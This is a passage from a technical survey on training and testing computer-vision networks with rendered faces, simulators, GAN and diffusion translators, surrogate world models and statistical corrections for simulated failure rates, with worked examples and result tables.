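| Landmarks, 300W common (error, lower is better) | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Landmarks, 300W challenging (error, lower is better) | 5.77 | 4.86 |
| Landmarks, 300W private (share of faces with an error above 10%) | 1.17% | 0.50% |

Rendered faces did slightly better on Helen, which has 2,000 training photographs, and slightly worse on LaPa, which has 18,176. This fits the idea that simulated pictures help most when photographs are scarce, but two small differences are weak evidence, and LaPa also has harder poses and expressions. The percentages in the last row correspond to seven and three of 600 photographs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The mean errors on the other two landmark sets are stronger evidence.

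### Adapting the labels

The landmark results depend on label adaptation, which corrects for consistent differences between the renderer's labels and human ones. After training the main network, Wood and colleagues trained a second, very small one to convert its predicted points into the positions that human annotators would choose. They trained it on pairs of predicted and human labels, without images, so it cannot locate a mouth that the main network missed. It can learn, for example, to move the jawline outwards to the visible edge of the face.

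On the challenging photographs, adaptation reduced the error from 8.43 to 4.86, and on the private set it reduced failures from 28 to 3. It barely changed the error of the network trained on photographs, which went from 3.44 to 3.37 on the common set and from 5.71 to 5.77 on the challenging one.

However, adaptation may correct more than labelling habits. If unrealistic eyebrows led the main network to place every eyebrow too low, the small network could learn to move them up. The improvement is therefore better read as an upper limit on the effect of labelling habits. Adaptation also requires human labels on real faces, so the final scores relied on some real data, although the main networks learned only from synthetic pictures.

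An engineer may not need to adapt the labels. For example, a drowsiness warning that uses the distance between the eyelids is unaffected if the renderer places both lids two pixels lower than a human would. But the engineer must then correct for this offset when scoring the network against human labels, because otherwise a successful repair could look like a failure.

### Removing one element at a time

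Wood and colleagues also trained the landmark network with parts of the method left out, including augmentation, which randomly alters each training picture. Appearance augmentation includes changes to colour, brightness and contrast, and geometric augmentation includes rotation and warping.

| Training method | Error, common | Error, challenging | Failures on 600 private photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
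| Complete | 3.09 | 4.86 | 3 |
| No clothing | 3.20 | 5.09 | 6 |
| No hair or clothing | 3.36 | 5.37 | 13 |
| Appearance augmentation only | 3.93 | 6.80 | 11 |
| No augmentation | 4.25 | 7.87 | 24 |

Leaving out augmentation raised the error on challenging photographs by 3.01, compared with 0.51 for leaving out hair and clothing. Artists made the hair and clothes by hand, whereas augmentation takes almost no effort and can vary each time the program reuses a picture. Geometric changes seem to have mattered more than changes in appearance, since adding them after the appearance changes reduced the error by a further 1.94. But Wood and colleagues did not test geometric changes alone, so this difference may depend on the order in which they added the two kinds.

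They attribute the effect of hair and clothing to realism, but bald heads without clothes are also less varied and lack conditions such as a fringe over the eyebrows or a pair of glasses. Giving every head the same realistic hairstyle would help separate the two explanations. Expression wrinkles offer another way to vary realism alone. Wood and colleagues' renderer lacked them, and *Mesh-Tension Driven Expression-Based Wrinkles for Synthetic Faces* (2022) adds them. Training one network with the wrinkles and another without them would change the realism but not the number of adjustable parameters.

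### Variety as a substitute for realism

The large effect of augmentation suggests that variety in the images can partly make up for a lack of realism. Domain randomisation takes this idea further by varying properties that should not affect the answer, often beyond realistic ranges, so that the network cannot rely on them.

For example, take a network that classifies heads as turned left or right, and a simulator whose lamp is always on the left. A head turned towards the lamp looks brighter, so the network can use both the position of the nose and the brightness of the face. Let +1 stand for left and −1 for right, and suppose that each clue equals the correct number plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A network that adds the two clues and uses the sign of the sum as its answer is correct 99.8% of the time. With the sun on the right, however, the brightness clue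 is reversed, so the clues cancel out on average and the network is correct only half the time.

If the engineer puts the lamp on a random side in every training picture, brightness no longer predicts the answer, so training reduces its weight to zero. The position of the nose alone gives the right answer 97.7% of the time, whichever side the light comes from. Accuracy on the original simulated pictures drops by about two points, but the network now works in conditions where it previously did no better than chance.

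This also explains how unusual combinations in the simulated faces made by Wood and colleagues, such as feminine faces with beards, can help training. They stop the network from using a beard to predict the shape of the jaw.

Some researchers have used much less realistic images. *Can Synthetic Faces Undo the Damage of Dataset Bias to Face Recognition* (2018) placed rendered faces on random textures instead of realistic backgrounds. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) trained networks on abstract shapes and textures produced by simple programs, then tested how well they predicted which pictures people consider similar. The best network agreed with people 82.4% of the time, within 0.9% of a network trained on real photographs. Abstract shapes can teach a network to compare pictures, but they can't teach it where the corner of a mouth is, because it learns nothing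 about real objects from them.

Domain randomisation works only if the varied property is irrelevant to the answer and its range covers real conditions. If an engineer randomises skin colour to include green and blue, a network that has to separate skin from a scarf loses a useful clue. Randomisation is also limited to the parameters the simulator offers. Image augmentation can add blur or tilt the whole picture, but it cannot move the nose's shadow if the simulator's lamp is fixed, or show eyes behind glasses if the simulator cannot draw glasses.

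Aljalbout and colleagues point out that transfer can succeed even if a simulator doesn't replicate reality exactly, as long as the trained system is robust to the differences. For a face simulator, this can justify adding variety instead of finer detail. Microsoft did some of both. From the 2020 framework by Baltrušaitis and colleagues to the 2021 version, it increased the number of hairstyles from 136 to 512 and the number of scanned people behind the shape model from 101 to 511. The 2020 report contains no training results, so we cannot tell how much these increases improved the networks.

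### Later training sets

Saleh, Aliakbarian and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) have since extended the approach from faces to whole bodies in *DAViD*. They trained networks using only rendered pictures, 300,000 in all, split equally between faces, upper bodies and full bodies. The networks estimate how far away the point shown in each pixel is, which way each surface faces, and which pixels belong to the person. They did not tailor the pictures to any test set, and they report accuracy similar to much larger models with a fraction of the training compute.

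Exact labels are probably a large part of the benefit, because nobody can mark the distance of every pixel by hand. *From Frames to Sequences* (2026) explains that people can instead be reconstructed from several cameras, but the resulting datasets cover few people and scenes and often lose fine detail. Still images, however realistic, cannot teach a network how a person moves, and the paper notes that most of the available data, even in large datasets, are static. It introduces a way to synthesise moving people.

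In face recognition, the label is the person's identity, and a network needs varied pictures of each person, for example at different angles and in different light. If a learned generator varies them too much, it produces a different person's face under the original label. A 3D renderer avoids this by keeping the shape and skin settings fixed while it changes the rest. Even so, only two of the 25 synthetic face-recognition datasets that Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025) review in *Beyond Real Faces* come from a 3D model alone.

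The review compares the accuracy of networks trained on different datasets, using results on five standard benchmarks.

| Training set | Pictures | Accuracy | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| VariFace | Synthetic | 95.67% | No |
| VIGFace | Synthetic | 94.91% | No |
| CASIA-WebFace | Real | 94.70% | No longer from its original source |
| Vec2Face | Synthetic | 93.52% | Yes |
| CemiFace | Synthetic | 93.22% | Yes |

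The network trained on VariFace made 18% fewer errors than the one trained on real photographs, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the dataset is private. Networks trained on the public datasets Vec2Face and CemiFace made 22% and 28% more errors, respectively, than the one trained on real photographs. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) counts both among the datasets that match real data, which seems too lenient given these error rates.

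The real dataset in this comparison, CASIA-WebFace, is also fairly small. It dates from 2014 and contains about half a million photographs of 10,000 people, while WebFace42M contains 42 million photographs of two million people. The comparison therefore doesn't show that synthetic faces can replace the largest collections of photographs.

*A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) reports that the first FRCSyn competition asked entrants to train on synthetic faces, with or without real ones, to reduce demographic bias and improve performance. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, training on synthetic faces alone performed slightly worse than training on real data in some scenarios, but it reduced demographic bias and made networks more robust to differences in pose and age and to partly hidden faces. This suggests that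 synthetic faces can supply conditions that a collection of photographs lacks, which is also the aim of a repair.

### Choices when repairing a found failure

The results on faces and bodies described so far all come from networks trained from scratch. A repair starts with a network that already works on many photographs, so retraining can also make it worse. The SEDE experiments give more direct evidence about repair. With the simpler simulator, retraining on random pictures lowered accuracy on photographs, and only pictures that followed SEDE's rules raised it.

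**The share of real pictures.** Retraining minimises a weighted average of two losses,

(1 − λ) *L*<sub>real</sub> + λ *L*<sub>sim</sub>

where λ is the share of simulated pictures. With 500 photographs and 20,000 rendered pictures, λ is about 0.98. A batch of 64 pictures, the group from which the program calculates one adjustment, then contains only one or two photographs on average. The look of the renderer and its labelling habits will dominate the training. If the engineer instead fills half of each batch with photographs, λ drops to 0.5, but the network sees each photograph 40 times as often as each rendered picture and may simply memorise the photographs.

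How much real images help depends on the size of the initial reality gap. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) describes a case in which real data added over 20 percentage points to the result from synthetic data alone. It argues that fine-tuning on even a small set of real scenes helps more than improving the synthetic images or the network's design. Wood and colleagues matched the performance of networks trained on real images without using any in training, so this advice does not hold for every simulator and task.

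In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, the landmark error began to level off at 100,000 random pictures, so adding more of them may not help much. If a dangerous shadow appears in one random picture out of 100, about five of 500 random pictures will contain it, compared with all 500 targeted ones. But targeting can create a new bias. If all 500 pictures show heads turned left, a pose network may start to predict "left" whenever the pose is unclear. The engineer can reduce this risk by adding pictures with the same shadow and other head poses, along with some of the original training pictures.

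Training on simulated pictures first and photographs last gives the network a chance to unlearn the renderer's look and labelling conventions. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* supports this order for networks trained on rendered scenes. When engineers retrain a network to repair a failure, however, the photographs may contain few examples of the missing condition, which is often why the network failed. If the last stage uses only photographs, the network may forget what it has just learned about shadows. Keeping some of the targeted simulated pictures in that stage should reduce the risk, though engineers would have to test this for each network.

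To avoid the weaknesses of the SEDE test, the engineer needs photographs of several new people that are not used to find the failures, choose the new pictures, adapt the labels or decide which retrained network to keep. Aljalbout and colleagues define the aim of transfer as making the performance gap between simulation and reality as small as possible, but the engineer should look at the error on these photographs instead, since the gap can be small even when the network fails often in both settings.

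The test should also count new failures separately. Suppose a network fails on 40 of 100 photographs with the shadow, each of a different person, before retraining and on 30 afterwards. If retraining fixed ten failures and caused none, a change this one-sided would arise by chance only about once in 500 trials. If it fixed 20 and caused ten new ones, which the engineer would have to explain, the net improvement is the same, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in ten trials.

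## Adding realism to rendered images, and testing in stages

Rendered images can cause failures that camera images would not, and retraining on these images can teach a network the look of the renderer. Engineers can reduce these problems in two ways while keeping the renderer's parameters and labels. They can pass each rendered scene through a learned translator that makes it look like a photograph, or they can search with a simulator that needs little compute and repeat only the most promising tests on a more faithful one.

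### How DESIGNATE combines a renderer with a translator

In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) present DESIGNATE, a translation method. They tested two networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class such as "road" or "car". One was trained on photographs of European streets (Cityscapes) and the other on photographs of the Martian surface (AI4MARS).

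The translator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. One generates pictures, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. The researchers trained the GAN on the same photographs they used to train the network under test, each paired with its mask, a map that gives the class of every pixel. For street scenes, the method works as follows.

1. The search algorithm chooses the position and orientation of a car in AirSim, a driving simulator.
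2. AirSim renders the view from the car and produces the mask for it.
3. The GAN turns the mask into a realistic picture of a European street.
4. The network under test segments this picture, and the program compares the result with AirSim's mask, which serves as ground truth.
5. The program discards unsuitable pictures, such as those with no car or with cars covering 40% of the view or more.
6. It gives each remaining picture one score for accuracy and one for similarity to the pictures already stored. The search looks for settings that make both scores low.
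7. After 100 rounds with 12 new pictures each, the engineer adds the stored pictures to the training set and retrains the network.

The accuracy score for street scenes is the intersection over union (IoU) for cars,

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of car pixels the network found, FP the number it wrongly marked as car, and FN the number it missed. If a car covers 100 pixels and the network finds 80 of them but also marks 20 pixels of road, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. For Mars, the score is the average IoU over all classes. The similarity score is 1/(1 + *d*), where *d* is the distance to the nearest stored picture, measured on features from a general-purpose network.

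In step 3, the GAN receives only the mask, not the rendered picture. Changing the car's position or orientation changes the mask and therefore the translated picture, but changing a setting that doesn't affect the mask, such as the height of the sun, has no effect. In a face simulator, turning the head would change the mask but moving the lamp would not, so this kind of translation could not reproduce a failure that depends on a shadow across the mouth. Engineers who need to vary such settings have to translate the rendered picture or give the GAN the missing information separately.

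### Results for city streets and Mars

Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with seven other methods. Three are variants of it: one ignores similarity, one measures similarity pixel by pixel, and one skips the translation. A fourth method translates scenes with random settings. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar pictures where the network fails on only one. The researchers ran it with and without translation. TACTIC uses a GAN to change the weather in real photographs.

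The researchers added as many as 900 pictures from each method to the original training photographs (2,975 for streets and 16,064 for Mars). They then retrained the network and tested it on 500 real photographs of streets or 966 of Mars. The table gives median scores. A low score on generated pictures means the method found hard tests, and a high score on photographs means retraining worked well.

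| Source of the pictures | Streets, generated | Streets, photographs | Mars, generated | Mars, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DESIGNATE, accuracy score only | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE, pixel similarity | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE, no translation | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Random settings, translated | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
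| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus, translated | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.84 | – | – |
| No new pictures, longer training | – | 0.84 | – | 0.47 |

Before retraining, the networks' median scores were 0.82 on street photographs and 0.44 on Martian ones. DESIGNATE raised these by 0.08 and 0.09, though longer training alone would have raised them by 0.02 and 0.03. The Mars network improved on difficult terrain, but its average score rose by only 0.04 and its 75th-percentile score fell from 0.77 to 0.69.

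Attaoui and colleagues recommend always adding a trained GAN to this kind of test, but their results support doing so only with DESIGNATE's own search. There, translation raised the score after retraining from 0.86 to 0.90 for streets and from 0.46 to 0.53 for Mars. It did not help DeepJanus, which scored 0.87 without translation and 0.86 with it on streets, and 0.50 either way on Mars.

The Martian results suggest that translation can remove false alarms. The search without translation found by far the hardest pictures, but retraining on them worked no better than training longer on the old photographs. The researchers attribute this to the crude look of the Martian simulator they built. Attaoui and Pastore explain in *DESIGNATOR*, a paper on the software version of the method, that an established alternative, PANGU, is proprietary and provides no segmentation labels.

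But translated pictures can also be too easy for the network. With random settings, its median score was 0.64 on translated Martian scenes and 0.44 on real photographs. For streets, the scores were much closer (0.85 and 0.82). The simulated Martian landscapes may have been simpler than the real ones, but whatever caused the gap, a good result on them would be weak evidence that a rover's network works on Mars.

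### Three translators in a driving test

In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) compared three translators that start from the rendered picture and need no matching photographs. CycleGAN trains one GAN to turn simulated pictures into realistic ones and another to do the reverse. Neural style transfer adjusts a picture step by step until its textures match those of a chosen example. SAEVAE, their own design, uses two autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it.

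They first train an autoencoder *V* on realistic pictures, so that it reconstructs these better than others. They then keep *V* fixed and train a second autoencoder *S* to minimise

‖*S*(*x*) − *x*‖₁ + α ‖*V*(*S*(*x*)) − *S*(*x*)‖₁

for simulated pictures *x*. The first term keeps the translated picture *S*(*x*) close to the original, and the second pushes it towards pictures that *V* reconstructs well. A larger α gives more weight to realism, but it also lets the content drift further from the label.

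Amini and Nejati used the simulator BeamNG to test four networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks had been trained on Udacity Jungle, a dataset that also comes from a simulator, so this part of the study measured translation between simulators, not from simulation to reality. Each network drove 100 random roads under each of the four conditions in the table. The lane departures are averages over the four networks.

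| | No translation | SAEVAE | CycleGAN | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering error on stored pictures | 0.522 | 0.364 | 0.469 | 0.522 |
| Lane departures per road | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Seconds of computing per simulated second | 1.94 | 2.11 | 2.72 | 19.37 |

On Udacity's own test pictures, the steering error was 0.245. SAEVAE therefore closed 57% of the gap between the two simulators, CycleGAN closed 19% and style transfer closed none. With SAEVAE, lane departures fell by 24% to 40%, depending on the network. The paper's headline figure of up to 80% fewer and less severe failures seems to come from a different measure, the car's average distance from the edge of the lane.

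Fewer departures are an improvement only if the missing ones were false alarms. A translator that makes lane markings clearer than a real camera would show them would also reduce departures, but by hiding real failures. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no vehicle drove the same roads outside the simulator.

Amini and Nejati checked that translation did not hide faults by counting the clusters that the test images formed in each network's internal activity. For one steering network, Dave2, the count rose from 2 to 104 with SAEVAE and to 82 with CycleGAN, but stayed at 2 with style transfer. They interpret more clusters as a sign that the tests found more faults. But they clustered all the test images, not just the failures, so the increase may only mean that the translated images were spread out differently.

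They also tested an object detector on real street photographs and simulated copies of them. SAEVAE raised the detector's precision score on the simulated pictures from 0.0065 to 0.0079, while the other two translators lowered it. These figures are weak evidence because the detector scored only 0.0143 out of 1 on the real photographs.

The running times matter more for driving simulations than for rendering faces. SAEVAE needs about 0.05 seconds per image, CycleGAN 0.30 and style transfer 4.69. Style transfer makes a driving simulation ten times slower, but it would add less than a quarter to the 20 seconds that IEE-Faces takes to render a face.

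### Diffusion models as translators

A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To translate a simulated picture into a realistic one, the model uses the simulated picture to guide these steps. *Sim2Real Diffusion* (2025) used this approach, which was slower than CycleGAN, for driving networks that learn by imitating a human driver. The network often steered real vehicles off course without translation, but with it completed several runs indoors and outdoors, on small and large vehicles, and needed about 64 times less training data.

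This shows that diffusion can help a network drive in the real world, but it doesn't show that failures on translated pictures are real. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, pictures from ControlNet, which steers a diffusion model, often agreed less well with the photographs than simulator-style pictures did. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that a picture is still synthetic even if a model learned its appearance from real data.

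### How translation can spoil a test

**GAN translation can erase the condition under test.** Attaoui and colleagues found that distant cars disappeared in translation because the GAN's training photographs contained no cars covering only a few pixels. Most of DeepJanus's failures involved such cars, which explains why its pictures became easier after translation. The researchers consider very distant cars irrelevant to safety, but a GAN may also erase any other condition missing from its training photographs. If the network under test learned from the same photographs, a tester would want to examine those missing conditions.

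TACTIC shows how misleading the result can be. In its pictures of rain and daytime snow, no cars were visible, although the labels still contained them. The network's median IoU on these pictures was about 0.10, which looks like a severe weakness in bad weather but is an error of the translator. (The overall TACTIC median of 0.82 is hard to reconcile with this, since the two conditions should make up 40% of its pictures.)

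An engineer can detect whether translation has weakened a test condition by measuring that condition again in the translated images. For example, if two rendered heads differ in angle by 20 degrees, and a separate head-angle estimator finds a difference of only five degrees after translation, the translator has removed most of the turn.

DESIGNATE automatically checks for cars that vanish when a rendered image is translated. It runs the network on both images and discards the pair if the IoU is more than 0.1 higher on the rendered one. The researchers chose this limit by sorting 1,000 random pairs by the difference in IoU and looking at the images. The check can catch a vanished car only if the network found it in the rendered image, so it misses tiny cars that the network did not detect there.

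The check also throws away useful failures. Suppose the network finds a car in a clean rendered street but misses it against realistic brickwork. Only the added realism could reveal this failure, but the check cannot distinguish it from a car that vanished during translation. At least a quarter of DESIGNATE's street pictures had an IoU of zero. If the check worked as described, the rendered versions of these pictures scored at most 0.1, so a search without translation could have found the same failures. It is unclear why the version without translation found so few of them.

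**The translator can move an edge, which makes the label wrong.** If it shifts a car ten pixels wide by two pixels to the side, a perfect network would mark the car where it appears, but its IoU with the original label would be only 8/12, or 0.67. For a car 100 pixels wide, the same shift would give an IoU of 98/102, or 0.96, so the error matters most for small objects. On a face 200 pixels wide, a shift of four pixels would use up two of the five percentage points of error that IEE allows.

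Amini and Nejati had a third party inspect their translated images for missing or unrecognisable roads and vehicles, and this person judged every image valid. Such an inspection would be unlikely to reveal a two-pixel shift. To detect one, people can mark edges or facial points on a sample of translated images, and the engineer can check whether their marks differ from the renderer's labels in a consistent direction.

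A GAN can invent content, such as a parked car where the mask contains only a building. A network that correctly detects this car gets a lower score. Measures such as FID are little help in catching the error, because the invented car may look real. An engineer can run several independent detectors on the translated image and have a person check any object that most of them find but that is missing from the scene description.

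Another approach uses a score that does not depend on the label. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, studied simulators that supply no labels. They got the best results for testing and retraining from transformation consistency, which measures whether the network's outputs for a picture and an altered copy agree. A moved edge does not affect this score. However, a network that makes the same mistake on both pictures gets a perfect score, so the score can miss failures that a correct label would expose.

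### Searching with a surrogate, confirming in the simulator

The second way to combine fidelity and configurability is to leave the rendered images unchanged and use two models, one of which needs less compute than the other. That one can be a learned surrogate, which predicts the result of a test without running it.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, tested three agents that had learned by trial and error: one parks a car, one keeps a humanoid body upright, and one drives a small car called DonkeyCar. Training such an agent leaves a log of what it observed, what it did and how each attempt ended. DreamTest learns a world model from this log, which predicts step by step how the agent and its surroundings will behave. In the simplest version of the search, it generates 3,000 random test settings and predicts *K* possible episodes for each. The score for a setting is

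*s* = (1/*K*) Σₖ Σₜ *p*ₖₜ *y*ₖₜ

where *p*ₖₜ is the predicted probability that episode *k* ends at step *t*, and *y*ₖₜ is the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. The simulator then runs only the 50 settings with the highest scores and decides which of them really fail.

The table gives the average number of new failures among 50 tests, where "new" means the setting was not already logged as a failure. The first two rows use the best search algorithm for each surrogate.

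| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best of random testing and fuzzing | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The lead over other surrogates on the humanoid could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10), but all the surrogates in the first two rows did far better than random testing.

The world model sometimes predicted that DonkeyCar would keep driving past the point where it crashed in the simulator. This did little harm, because the search only needs failures to rank above passes. A surrogate therefore needs much less fidelity than a simulator used to decide whether a test passes or fails.

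Good predictions can make a search too narrow. When a genetic algorithm started from known DonkeyCar failures, it found an average of 36.8 failures per run, but 33.0 of these were exact repeats. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate identified the dangerous area around each known failure so precisely that the search never left it. Ranking new random settings avoided this problem.

Whether a surrogate is worth training depends on how long the tests it replaces take. For parking, DreamTest's ten world models took about 20 minutes each to train, or 200 minutes in total, and ranking the settings took another 30 seconds. The 50 highest-ranked settings contained 6.6 new failures, while random testing found about 0.5 in 50. If a simulator run takes 30 seconds, 200 minutes allow 400 more random tests, which would find about four failures, so the surrogate adds little in a single campaign.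 If a test takes ten minutes, as one on a physical robot might, 200 minutes allow only 20 random tests, which would find 0.2 failures on average.

### Dividing a fixed budget between two stages

The same calculation works for two face simulators. Suppose a team has ten hours on one machine, a simple simulator that takes 20 seconds per picture and a more faithful one that takes 100 seconds. Assume that the network fails on 10% of random faces in the simple simulator and on 2% in the faithful one, and that 15% of the failures in the simple simulator recur in the faithful one. (The times are those of IEE-Faces and IEE-Humans, but the failure rates are invented.)

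| Plan | Simple pictures | Faithful pictures | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful simulator only | 0 | 360 | 7.2 |
| Simple first, then confirm every failure | 1,200 | 120 | 18 |
| The same, plus 72 spot checks on passes | 960 | 96 + 72 | 14.8 |

With two stages, each random face takes 30 seconds on average, 20 for the simple picture and 10 more because one face in ten also needs a faithful one. The team finds two and a half times as many failures as with the faithful simulator alone. The advantage disappears if fewer than 6% of the failures in the simple simulator recur in the faithful one, because most of the faithful pictures are then of false alarms. A guided search in the first stage would find more failures to confirm, but more of them may come from the simple simulator's flaws, which would lower the share that recurs.

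The two-stage plan also misses some failures. Of the 1,200 faces, 24 would fail in the faithful simulator, but six of these pass in the simple one and never reach the second stage. In the third plan, the team spends two hours rendering 72 randomly chosen passes in the faithful simulator and can expect to find only 0.4 failures. Even if all 72 pass again, up to about 4% of the faces that passed in the simple simulator could still fail in the faithful one (at 95% confidence), so a check of this size reveals a problem reliably only when the simple simulator misses many failures.

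A team can use the second simulator to confirm a failure only if it accepts the same settings. For example, a team could not use IEE-Humans to confirm a failure that depends on a camera mounted to one side, so they would have to test it directly on real photographs.

### Two simulators that have to agree

Two simulators can also be used as equals, rather than one checking the other. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) call such a pair "digital siblings" in *Two is Better Than One*. They tested three lane-keeping networks in the simulators Udacity and BeamNG. They used a search to generate difficult roads for each simulator separately, then ran every road in the other simulator too. They grouped similar roads, combined the results for each group, and reported a failure only where both simulators agreed.

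The study's reference was a digital twin, a detailed simulation of one particular vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric car. The two sibling simulators together predicted the twin's failures better than either did alone. Because the twin is also a simulation, the study did not test agreement with the physical car.

Requiring two simulators to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. Suppose each simulator shows 80% of the real failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe roads, and that their errors are independent. Requiring agreement then catches 64% of the real failures and raises a false alarm on only 1% of the safe roads. Counting a failure in either simulator catches 96% of the real failures but raises a false alarm on 19% of the safe roads. Requiring agreement suits a team that can run only a few physical tests, while a team assessing safety might prefer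 to follow up every failure. Both rules work less well if the simulators share a flaw.

### Correcting a simulated failure rate with a few real tests

None of these searches can tell a manufacturer how often the network will fail, because they choose difficult settings on purpose. To estimate a failure rate, the tester has to draw settings at random, run all of them in simulation, and repeat a random few in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this for robots with a method called prediction-powered inference. In its general form, the estimate of the real failure rate is

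*Ȳ* − β (*C̄* − γ)

where *Ȳ* is the failure rate in the real tests, *C̄* is the simulated failure rate for the same settings, γ is the simulated failure rate over the whole large set, and β determines how strongly to correct.

Suppose the network fails 8% of 5,000 simulated tests. The tester repeats 100 of them in reality, and the network fails 15, compared with 10 of the same 100 in simulation. This sample was therefore slightly harder than usual in simulation (10% compared with 8%). With β = 1, the estimate of the real failure rate is 15% − (10% − 8%), or 13%. This method works even if the simulated failure rate is wrong, as long as the network fails more often in simulation on the settings that also cause real failures.

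Statisticians call this a control variate, as *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) notes. According to *Sim2Val* (2025), with the best β and a very large number of simulated tests, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its value without simulation, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.9, 19 real tests are as informative as 100 would be without simulation. At 0.5, the tester needs 75.

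In the LeoRover experiment's 120 comparisons of simulated and physical runs, the correlation between the verdicts was about 0.53. At that correlation, about 72 real tests supplemented by simulation would be as informative as 100 real tests alone. This modest saving would differ for another mix of easy and hard tests.

The paired tests have to be a random sample and should not be the ones used to train the surrogate. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) therefore trains its predictor on one set of resource-intensive simulations and draws new cases for the estimate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies the same correction locally. It predicts where a resource-intensive system will fail by combining that system's results with those of a less intensive one in similar scenarios,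 and uses the prediction to choose the next test.

This method still cannot measure the rate of very rare failures. If a network fails once in 1,000 real situations, 100 random real tests will contain no failure about 90% of the time. When that happens, the best β calculated from those tests and the estimated failure rate are both zero, however many simulated tests the team has run.

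## Learned generators of faces and other images as test simulators

Image translation starts from a rendered scene, but a learned generator can produce the whole image. Its faces often look far more realistic than rendered ones, but without a 3D scene the tester has to find usable controls and then check what else they change.

### How the two main kinds of generator make a picture

The generator in a GAN turns a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture in one pass. Similar vectors usually give similar faces, but changing a single number may alter hair, lighting and age all at once.

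To control a particular attribute, such as age, testers look for an attribute direction. They generate several thousand faces, have people score each one for age, and fit a linear model *n* · *z* + *b* that predicts the score from the latent vector *z*. The vector *n* is the direction in which the predicted age rises fastest, so adding a positive multiple of *n* to the latent vector of a new face should make it look older.

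A diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps, first learns to predict the noise that a program has added to photographs. Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Controller*, give the average result of one step as

(1/√α) ( *x* − (β/√(1 − ᾱ)) ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) )

where *x* is the unfinished picture, *t* the step, *c* a condition such as a text prompt, and ε the predicted noise. The numbers α, β and ᾱ come from a fixed schedule. The program then adds a small amount of fresh noise and repeats the step.

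A tester can write the prompt and decide how strongly it acts. The usual method, called guidance, makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it (∅), and exaggerates the difference:

(1 + λ) ε(*x*, *c*, *t*) − λ ε(*x*, ∅, *t*)

A tester can also supply a spatial guide, such as an outline or a map of where the road is. ControlNet feeds this guide into a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model and adds the copy's output to that of the original, whose weights stay fixed.

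| Control | What the tester supplies | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | A list of numbers | What each number does |
| Attribute direction | Scored example faces and a step size | Which other attributes change |
| Text prompt | Words | How many objects appear, where, and how strongly an attribute shows |
| Spatial guide | Edges, landmarks or a mask | Colour, texture and light |

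### Why these controls are weaker than a renderer's parameters

A renderer can turn a head by 20 degrees without moving the light, but in a learned generator, attributes that occur together in the training photographs tend to change together. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

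Orthogonalisation reduced this effect by removing from each direction the part that also changes another attribute. Suppose the latent vector has only two numbers, the second number is the gender score, and the direction for hair length is (0.8, 0.6). Moving one unit in that direction raises the hair score by 1 and the gender score by 0.6. Orthogonalisation changes the direction to (1, 0), and moving 1.25 units along it raises the hair score by 1 without changing the gender score. The method can only correct for attributes that somebody has scored, and only as far as a linear model describes them.

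The range of a direction is also hard to know, because the steps have no natural unit. Balakrishnan and colleagues set the limits by trial and error, at −1.5 and 1.7 for skin colour and −0.5 and 0 for hair length. They add that no tool exists for estimating which faces and combinations of attributes a given generator can produce.

### ConfigNet: a renderer's settings in a learned generator

In *CONFIG* (2020), Kowalski, Garbin and colleagues at Microsoft introduced ConfigNet, a learned generator that can be controlled with the settings of a renderer. They trained it on 60,000 unlabelled photographs and 30,000 faces from the renderer of Baltrušaitis and colleagues.

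Each rendered face has 304 settings, divided into 12 groups such as expression, facial hair, head shape and lighting. Small networks convert the groups into separate parts of a latent vector of 145 numbers, though head rotation needs no conversion. Another network converts a photograph into a vector of the same form, and one shared generator turns either kind of vector into a picture. During training, an additional network classifies each vector as coming from a photograph or a render. The other networks are trained to make it fail, which pushes both kinds of face into the same latent space. To give a photographed child a beard, the tester replaces only the facial-hair part of the child's vector with one computed from the renderer's settings.

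Kowalski and colleagues measured realism by the FID between each set of pictures and real photographs, where lower is better.

| Pictures | FID |
|---|---|
| Photographs reproduced by ConfigNet | 33.41 |
| The same, with ConfigNet trained without renders | 33.49 |
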